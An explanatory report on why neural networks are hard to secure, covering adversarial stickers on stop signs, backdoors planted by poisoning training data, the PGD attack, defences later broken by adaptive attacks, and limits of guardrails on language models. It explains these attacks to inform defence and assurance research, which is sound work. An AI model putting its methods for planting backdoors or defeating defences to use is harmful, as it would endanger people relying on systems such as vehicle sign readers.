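# Why opaque neural networks are hard to secure, and what research could provide guarantees

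## What is a black box, and what does it mean to assure its security?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a road sign, by doing arithmetic with a large table of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs match a collection of examples. These networks recognise faces, read medical scans and interpret what a car's cameras record, and some people would gain from making them fail. Engineers call such a network a black box because people cannot tell from its inner workings why it behaves as it does. This makes it hard to secure, since most of the usual ways of checking software depend on someone understanding how the software works.

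### How a network is made

Take a classifier for traffic signs. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which a computer stores as 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layer of the network consists of many units, and each unit does one small sum. It multiplies its input numbers by weights of its own, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. In many networks the result then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces anything negative by zero:

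output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 gives 1 for the input (1, 0.5), because 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. For the input (0.2, 0.6), the sum is −0.7, so the unit gives 0. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on, until the last layer produces one score for each type of sign. The program reports the type with the highest score.

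The zeroing step makes the network behave like a different weighted sum for each combination of units that are on or off, and 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Without this step, all the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, which is too crude to tell road signs apart.

Training starts from random weights. The developer supplies photographs with correct labels and a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.36 when p is 0.7 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Calculus then yields the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

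θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights and biases together, L is the average loss and η is the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over many batches of examples. Each step is designed only to reduce the loss, so a weight need not correspond to anything a person could name.

Neural networks also have many weights. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, lists about 60,000 for LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, and about 135 million for VGG-16, an image classifier whose inputs are photographs of the size given above.

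A sign-reading program written by hand might contain a line that interprets a red octagon as "stop". A reviewer can read that line, consider whether it would work on a faded sign, and correct it. If a dishonest colleague added a line that reports a speed limit of 100 whenever a sign has a yellow square on it, a reviewer might well miss it in a long program, but the line would be there to find. In a neural network, the same behaviour can be spread over thousands of weights, none of which looks odd.

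Developers accept this because hand-written rules work badly on photographs. Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge that such rules cannot compete with deep networks in vision and speech. But they report that for tabular data, which is common in finance and health care, decision trees and lists of rules usually do better than complex networks, and a human can read them. Some applications therefore don't need a black box.

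### Two meanings of "black box"

"Black box" can describe two different situations. In the first, an outsider can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but knows little or nothing else about it. Security researchers call this query access, and they call an attack that relies on it alone a "black-box attack". In the second, the owner has white-box access, meaning the full architecture and every weight. The owner can rerun any calculation and look at any intermediate number, but still cannot explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a stop sign. This report always uses "black box" in the second sense.

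Keeping outsiders in the dark is in any case a weak defence. An attacker with query access can estimate from the answers which changes to an input will help. According to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, work out an attack on the substitute and try it on the real target, where it often still succeeds. (The labels vary between documents. Berghoff and colleagues file attacks through a substitute under "grey-box", while the NIST taxonomy discusses them alongside black-box methods.)

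White-box access helps an attacker more than it helps the owner. The attacker needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which standard software can compute without anyone understanding the network. The owner wants to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, which is harder to work out from the weights.

### What assurance consists of

Assurance is evidence that justifies confidence that a system meets a stated requirement. For security, the requirement has to hold even while someone is trying to break it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities for general-purpose AI, takes its vocabulary from systems engineering. A specification is an exact definition of the desired behaviour. Verification gives grounds for believing that the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification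 and the finished system are what people needed. Assurance is the wider process that includes all three. For example, a sign reader built to a specification that omitted snow could pass verification and still be unsuitable for a car.

For ordinary software the evidence comes from four activities. Developers write a specification, reviewers inspect the code, testers run the program on chosen inputs, and for the most critical parts specialists prove that the code meets the specification on every input. A network strains all four:

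- Specification: nobody can write down in terms of pixel values what counts as a stop sign, so a pile of labelled photographs has to stand in for the definition.
- Inspection: a reviewer can read every weight without coming across a rule.
- Testing: the test photographs resemble those the developers collected, whereas an attacker may choose any of the 2¹²⁰⁴²²⁴ images that the input format allows.
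- Proof: a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and even where there is one, the on-and-off combinations of the units can make the work grow very fast with the size of the network.

Machine learning is furthest from established security practice on the last of these. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Under that model, an operator has to keep renewing assurance. Narrower proofs about particular networks and inputs are still possible, and they provide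 most existing guarantees.

### One stop sign, several attacks

Suppose an attacker wants to use a yellow sticker to make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100. The attacker could do this in two ways, which can look much the same from the road but call for different defences.

In the first, the network is finished and nobody has tampered with it. The attacker designs the sticker to fool it. The result is an adversarial input, or adversarial example, which Vassilev and colleagues define as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" once the model is in use. The usual method is training turned around. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and alters the pixels so that the loss on the correct label goes up. Written as a problem to solve, it is:

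maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph, y is its correct label, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is assumed to make. The attacker takes a step, trims the total change to fit within the budget, and repeats.

The double bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image, the ℓ₂ distance is straight-line distance, and ℓ₀ counts how many numbers have changed. Researchers often choose a small ℓ∞ budget, say 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, because people do not notice changes of that size. A sticker that covers 40 by 40 pixels touches only about 3 per cent of the image, but turning red into yellow can change a pixel's green value by some 200 steps. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can change a given output, so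 a certificate for the ℓ∞ budget of 8 would not cover the sticker. Attacks also do not have to be invisible. Berghoff and colleagues note that even a blatant change may go unnoticed in applications where no human looks at the data, such as network traffic analysis.

Stickers also have to work as the car approaches from changing angles, in changing light, with dirt on the lens, so a physical attack takes considerably more effort than one on a stored image. It is still feasible. The NIST taxonomy describes work by Eykholt and colleagues, who evaded a sign classifier under varying physical conditions by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

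The second way begins before training. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, the attacker adds photographs of stop signs with yellow sticky notes on them to the training data and labels them "speed limit 100". Gradient descent lowers the loss on these pictures as it does on all the others, so the trained network associates the note with the speed limit. This association is a backdoor, and the note is its trigger. The network still recognizes stop signs without a note, and an ordinary test set contains hardly any signs with one, so the measured accuracy stays the same. In biometric checks, the trigger might be a particular pair of sunglasses, which would make the system identify anyone wearing them as one chosen person.

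Planting a backdoor through the data is one form of data poisoning, which means altering or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Cruder forms have no trigger. An attacker who mislabels signs at random lowers accuracy on all kinds of sign, and testing will show it. Mislabelling only stop signs is harder to notice. If they make up 2 per cent of the test photographs and the network gets half of them wrong, overall accuracy drops by one percentage point. An attacker may also alter the weights instead of the original training data, for example by retraining a finished network and passing it on to others who build on it.

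How good a defence is depends on which of these attackers it has to stop. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The newest version of NIST's scheme for this, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is a public draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. Like the 2025 edition, it classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The emphasis has changed, however. In its bulletin on the release, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf, and writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier editions had "AI".

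The scheme distinguishes the two stickers on the stop sign. The designed sticker is an attack at the stage of use, and the attacker must control the sign and know something about the network, whether through its weights, through queries or through a substitute network. The backdoor requires control of some training data and, later, of the sign. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the network receives in use.

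A threat model also includes assumptions about how much the attacker knows and how much effort they will spend. On knowledge, Berghoff and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, by which a system must stay secure even when its design is public. Defenders must then plan for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. On effort, an attacker who has an easier route, such as pulling a bag over a stop sign, will probably take it. There is some evidence for this from the field. The NIST taxonomy cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients. White-box analysis gives the worst case, which is the right case to consider when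 a failure could kill someone, but it is a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

### The German diagnosis of 2020

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel were writing for a security agency that might one day have to certify such systems, and their paper is now useful mainly for how it describes the problem. Their central claim is that attacks on a network "can essentially only be detected from incorrect behaviour of the model", and not by inspecting the model itself. Incorrect behaviour may be hard to notice, and with a backdoor it may not appear until the attacker uses the trigger. They therefore wanted protection to begin earlier, with documentation and cryptographic signatures on training data.

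The word "essentially" leaves room for partial insight into a network, and the paper describes two ways of getting it. The first uses an explanation method that scores how much each pixel contributed to an output. When the scores for many images are grouped by similarity, the stop signs with yellow notes form a small, separate cluster among the "speed limit 100" results. The second searches a network's internal activity for training examples it has handled as exceptions. Both approaches examine the network's interior indirectly, start from examples that already contain the trigger, and lack a guarantee. Berghoff and colleagues warned that an adaptive attacker might circumvent the search for exceptions, and that an attacker can craft inputs that completely change the explanation without changing the output.

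They called for more work on explanation methods, whose capabilities and limits were poorly understood, and on formal verification, where they found few results and even fewer practical ones. They expected both to work better on small models, so they recommended keeping networks in safety-critical systems as small as the task allows, or splitting a system into modules that people could check one at a time. They left open whether anyone could ever certify an arbitrary network. They thought it possible that guarantees would remain probabilistic, in which case somebody would have to decide how much residual risk to accept.

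## Why can testing not show that a network is safe from attack?

Developers usually use test results as evidence that a neural network works. They keep some labelled examples out of training, run the trained network on them and count the mistakes. The count supports a definite claim about accidental failures, though a weaker one than people tend to assume.

### What a clean test run is worth

Suppose a sign reader gets 10,000 test photographs right in a row. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. At p = 0.0003 that chance is about 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is smaller still, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.0003. For n tests without a failure, the same reasoning gives

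(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because none of their patients had come to harm so far.

A failure rate of 0.0003 means 300,000 failures over a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion, the tester would need three billion tests without a failure, all independent and correctly labelled.

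The rule also assumes that the test photographs come from the same mix of situations as the ones the car will meet, and an attacker breaks that assumption on purpose. Say that one in a trillion of the photographs a car's camera would naturally record makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit. No feasible test would find it, and as a source of accidents it would hardly matter. But an attacker who finds that photograph, or constructs it, can present it every time, and then the failure rate is 100 per cent. The figure 3/n limits how often failures turn up by chance. It has no bearing on whether someone who is looking for a failure can find one. (Backdoors are an extreme case, since an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the trigger.)

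### Random noise as a test

A more thorough tester could repeatedly add random noise to each photograph and check whether the network's answer ever changes. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that this test can miss weaknesses that an attacker finds easily.

Think of an image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in the image. Somewhere near the point is the decision boundary, the surface at which the network's answer changes. Sutton and colleagues first consider a boundary that is flat near the image and lies at distance r, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change of size r. A tester who does not know the direction picks changes at random from a ball of radius R around the image, with R at least as large as r. The chance that one such change crosses the boundary is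 at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

A small photograph of a road sign, 30 by 30 pixels in colour, has d = 2,700. If the noise can be five times as large as the attack, the chance is below 1 in 10²⁴, because in a space with that many dimensions almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks. Some of these distinguished two types of German traffic sign, typically with 98.5 per cent accuracy on the test images. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 77 per cent of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image. When the changes could be up to twice as large as the successful attack, only 0.36 per cent of the vulnerable images were ever misread. The figure was 5.1 per cent at five times the size and 36 per cent at ten times. The researchers repeated the test with ResNet50, a standard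 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack worked on 94.2 per cent of the images, and random changes ten times as large caused errors on 2.5 per cent of those.

These rates are low, but they are far higher than the formula predicts. With a flat boundary, 2,000 tries at five times the size should practically never succeed. Either real boundaries curve a good deal at that scale, or the attack had not found the shortest way across. The theorem is therefore best read as describing an idealised case. The measurements support the practical point without it, since a tester who used noise of twice the necessary size would have passed more than 99 per cent of the images that an attacker could flip. On another set of photographs, training with large random changes also hardly reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack, and it made them much less accurate.

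### Testing by attack

A more serious tester does what an attacker would do. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, a specific version of the search that produces the sticker for the stop sign. It starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and repeatedly moves every number in the image a fixed step α up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

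Here θ and y are the weights and the correct label, as before, and Π trims the result to fit the budget. The loss usually stops rising after a modest number of steps. If the network still gives the right answer, the tester can try again from another starting point. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly even under attack.

Developers can use the same search in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a problem with two layers:

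min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over labelled examples. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for weights that keep the loss as low as possible even after that change (the outer minimum). Adversarial training attacks each batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

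If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and the loss was small on every example, this would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on those examples. But PGD stops at a local maximum, a point from which small steps no longer raise the loss, and there may be a higher maximum elsewhere. Adversarial training therefore minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss, which can be too low but not too high.

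Mądry and colleagues had experimental reasons to think the error is small. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture has held up well against later attacks. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, kept 46 per cent accuracy under their strongest attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses later ones, lists it at 44 per cent.

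*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaderboard whose operators test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular network. The best results by robust accuracy follow, with an undefended network for comparison. The budget is the largest change an attack may make to any one number in the input, on a scale of 0 to 255.

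| Test images | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The two defended CIFAR results come from RobustBench. The ImageNet result comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so the records have stood for some time.

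Going from zero to almost 74 per cent is real progress. But even with 300 million synthetic images added to the training data, an attacker can make the network misclassify about 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs with barely noticeable changes, on top of the 6 per cent it misreads without any attack. The defence also sacrifices more ordinary accuracy than the first two rows suggest, because the undefended network there is mediocre and the best reach 99.5 per cent. Where Bunzel could compare defended and undefended networks of the same architecture, the average loss of ordinary accuracy ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the images and the budget. In a medical scanner, that loss would mean misreading more ordinary scans in order to resist attacks that may be rare.

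### Defences that fell to the next attack

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a network that classifies an image correctly under one attack may still fail on it under another. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, until an attack adapted to it brought the figure down to 73.10. Another network dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers reused attacks made against the older network it was built on. The ImageNet record in the table also belongs to a MeanSparse network and was measured with AutoAttack alone, so it may be a little too high.

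Earlier corrections were much larger. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with white-box access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for depriving the attacker of a usable gradient without removing the network's weak spots.

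A cleaning step might round off pixel values before the network receives the image. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets stuck. But because the step barely changes the picture, an attacker can run it normally when computing the network's answer and ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough. Against defences that alter the image at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, and the accuracy of four fell to zero. The two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

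Some test results reveal such a defence. If random guessing finds adversarial inputs where gradient search finds none, the gradient search is not working. The same is true if an attacker allowed to change the picture without limit sometimes fails, since that attacker could replace the whole picture. A test can be poor without showing these signs. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, whereas "a defender must show no attack can succeed".

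Much the same has since happened with language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated twelve recent defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The majority of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, who also led the work on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that repeated rounds of attack and repair can never remove every weakness, at least in systems that take prompts. NIST announced the proof in June 2026. It concerns guardrails, the rules, filters and monitors that are supposed to block unacceptable requests.

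Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts text of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its operator has a policy under which some prompts are unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting harmless words in front of it. A checker, C, represents the guardrails. Given a statement T and a proposed proof p, it returns 1 if T is true and p is a proof of T that it can verify, and otherwise it does not. The theorem is that every checker has a blind spot:

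for every C there is a true T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for all p

The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem. For a large number n and any prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, so T is true of infinitely many of them. A program could search through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. So for a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt, the checker would have accepted a proof that no program this short can output that prompt,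 which is a contradiction. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of T for any unacceptable prompt, even when T is true.

Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through. In announcing this result, NIST said that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The proof does not establish that conclusion. The statement the checker cannot verify is about program length, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether a prompt is acceptable. The search program in the proof even goes through the unacceptable prompts one by one, which is possible only if a program can list them. The theorem also applies to a system that refuses every prompt, since its checker still cannot verify some truths about program length, yet no attack on that system can succeed.

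Nobody would want such a system. The conclusion follows from the theorem only if we also assume that a useful system has to answer a wide range of requests, and that people can disguise harmful requests as legitimate ones. Vassilev argues for something like this. One of his examples is a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. This is a good reason to expect gaps in guardrails, but it is based on experience with language rather than on Gödel's work.

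A real language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so there are finitely many possible prompts. Vassilev proves a second theorem for this case. If short programs can produce all the unacceptable prompts, T is false of every one of them and the checker correctly never accepts it. Otherwise the earlier argument applies. The blind spot again concerns program length. In principle, a finite set of prompts has a complete table of correct decisions, so a perfect guardrail is logically possible. But the set is so large that, as Vassilev observes, the Earth does not have the resources to go through every prompt that fits into a modern system.

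However, a single check can cover many inputs. The rule "reject anything longer than 100 characters" handles infinitely many prompts at once. For the sign reader, a budget of 8 lets each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph take up to 17 values, so an attacker can produce roughly 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ images. No one could test them all, but a certificate for that photograph would cover all of them, and Vassilev's theorem does not rule out such a certificate.

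A weakness can exist and still be harmless if exploiting it takes too much effort. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key always has a weakness in the sense of the theorem, because anyone who guessed the key could read the message. But trying every key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years, so the weakness is harmless if guessing is the best available attack. A defender therefore needs a minimum on the attacker's effort. Vassilev's proof does not establish one, and he points out that it does not show attackers how to find a weakness either. Nobody has established such a minimum for the networks in wide use, and the record of broken defences suggests that the effort has often been small.

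NIST therefore advises operators to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Operators should employ red teams, people who search for new adversarial prompts before real attackers find them, and keep updating the guardrails with what the red teams discover. They should also prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The broken defences of 2018 and 2025 would justify this policy even without the theorem. But an operator cannot easily tell when attacks have become expensive enough, because a red team that finds nothing in a month has shown only that the attacks it tried failed. Updating also creates a problem for a network in a car or a medical device. Once its developers change the weights, the clean tests behind the 3/n bound are evidence only about the old network.

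## Are adversarial inputs a consequence of high-dimensional geometry?

Sutton and colleagues measured networks that withstand large random changes to an image but fail on a much smaller change chosen to fool them. One family of explanations attributes this to the number of dimensions in the input. Better training will not help much if dimension makes fragility unavoidable, but research could still improve robustness if dimension only makes fragility likely or robustness difficult to achieve.

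### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they behave too much like weighted sums, which are linear. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of the d numbers in an image. The attacker may change each number by ε, and moves it up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

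ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = εmd

where m is the average size of a weight. If the attacker chose the directions by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical total would be εm√d. The chosen change therefore moves the score √d times as far as the random one. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real network by treating it as a weighted sum near the image and moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This fast gradient sign method is in effect a single large step of PGD. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with changes of a quarter of the brightness range, which leave the digits legible. A plain weighted sum trained to tell 3s from 7s misread 1.6 per cent of the original images and 99 per cent of the altered ones.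 A deeper network trained on all ten digits misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Training that network on digits with random changes of the same size hardly helped (86.2 per cent), but training it on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

The factor of 388 compares a chosen change with a random one. The chosen change may still be too small to alter the answer, because the scores of the two classes may also be far apart. Suppose the images of two classes differ by Δ in every number, and each weight has the sign of that difference. The scores then differ by Δmd. This gap grows with d as fast as the attack's effect on the score, so the attacker needs an ε of at least Δ/2 in any number of dimensions. High dimension helps the attacker only if the weights follow something other than the main difference between the classes.

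There is also evidence against the linear explanation itself. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region where the same units are on. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method for finding every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one region to another. If Goodfellow and colleagues were strictly right, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the line between them crossed many regions, usually more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient at the original image predicted the gradients along the line with an average error above 250 per cent. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer crossings, so they were more linear than ordinary ones.

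This is evidence against linearity as the cause of fragility. The fast gradient sign method still fooled the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined, so the argument that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output still holds.

### Almost everything lies near an error

A more general argument makes no assumption about how the classifier works. Consider strings of n = 10,000 bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a classifier that gets 1 per cent of the strings wrong. One might expect a typical string to be thousands of bit flips away from the nearest error. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, use an inequality of Michel Talagrand's to show that it is much closer. If the errors make up a share μ of all strings, the share of strings within b flips of an error is at least

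1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ

With μ = 0.01 and b = 303, this comes to 99 per cent. Changing 3 per cent of the bits can therefore turn almost any string into one that the classifier gets wrong, wherever the errors are. This is because nearly all random strings have between 4,850 and 5,150 ones. About 1 per cent have more than 5,116, and even if the errors are all in that group, they are close to nearly all other strings. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies close to any region that is not tiny, which mathematicians call concentration of measure.

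The same thing happens with noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider noisy copies of an image, made by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number. If a model gets a share μ of the copies wrong, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1 per cent that is 2.33σ, although the noise itself has moved a photograph of 150,528 numbers by about 388σ. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the limit to 4.75σ. This holds for every possible model, but it concerns the noisy copies, and the clean photograph could be further from an error.

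*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any data distribution that is concentrated in this sense. On such data, every classifier with a noticeable error rate is vulnerable to small changes to its inputs. A perfect classifier would not be vulnerable, because no image would be near a misclassified one.

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues closes that loophole under a further assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it for images whose numbers run from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images. An image from that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of an image that gets a different answer, with probability at least

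1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the space of images. If the class's images were spread evenly over that space, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Spreading that change evenly over an image's 150,528 numbers would alter each by less than one brightness step.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Images spread evenly over the whole space would look like static on an old television. Photographs of stop signs occupy a tiny part of that space, which makes U enormous. If each number in the photographs of some class used only half of its possible range, U would be at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 182. That equals a change of about 120 brightness steps in every number, which would wreck the picture. Real photographs are even more restricted, because neighbouring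 pixels tend to be similar.

Pal and colleagues (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localised, meaning that most of the probability of at least one class lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They call such data "concentrated", but this is different from the concentration of measure that the impossibility theorems rely on. Localisation does not guarantee robustness, because two localised classes may still lie close together.

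Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on photographs. They shrank high-resolution images in stages, which changes the dimension but not the subject. As resolution rose, the volume occupied by each class fell exponentially, contrary to what most of the impossibility theorems assume. Yet attacks needed steadily less distortion to reach a given success rate across a range of networks, including some built for robustness. Making the network give one particular wrong answer took only a little more distortion than making it give any wrong answer, and that gap narrowed as resolution rose. So dimension matters in practice, but not for the reason the theorems give. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the network architecture.

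In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made an earlier attempt to measure concentration directly. Assuming a classifier must be wrong on a certain share of images, they looked for the error region of that size with the fewest other images near it. Searching all possible regions is impossible, so they searched simple shapes, such as everything outside a set of boxes, and proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the shapes become more complex and the sample grows. On standard image collections including MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found error regions with far fewer images nearby than those of the best defended networks. In most settings, then, concentration explains only part of those networks' vulnerability. The finding does not show that anyone can train a classifier with such an error region.

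### Networks with random weights

Another line of theory ignores the data and studies networks before training, when their weights are random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2020, Daniely and Shacham proved that in random ReLU networks of fixed depth, with layers that get narrower, a change of about 1/√d of the input's length is enough to flip the answer. Later work removed the condition on width. These results cover fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. But most image classifiers are convolutional, which means that each unit receives input from only a small patch and the same weights apply at every position.

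Daniely (2025) showed in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that small adversarial changes exist in these networks too, but gave no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel then proved that a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 95 per cent, and that the step is about as short as in the fully connected case.

Their proof has three parts. For a typical input, the output of a random network is at most some constant a, whatever the dimension. The gradient of the output has length at least some constant C. And the gradient hardly changes nearby, so that within a distance of 2a/C it keeps at least two thirds of that length. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least

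(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so a positive output turns negative. The distance 2a/C does not grow with the dimension, whereas the length of a typical input grows as √d.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The number of channels (values stored at each position) must be at least some constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels, and the logarithm for 224 by 224 positions is about 11, so the theorem does not obviously cover ordinary photographs.

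These results establish that a network can be fragile before it has seen any data. Developers start training from similar random weights, so training has to remove the fragility to produce a robust network. The theorems do not show that training fails to do this. A random network's output is close to zero for every typical input, so a small change to the input can flip its sign. Training pushes the outputs for different classes apart and makes the weights depend on each other, so the proofs no longer apply. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to almost 74 per cent, which shows that a network's initial fragility does not determine how robust it will be after training.

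### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network that has learned its task may tolerate only 1/√d as much change to its input as the best possible classifier for that task, where d is the input dimension.

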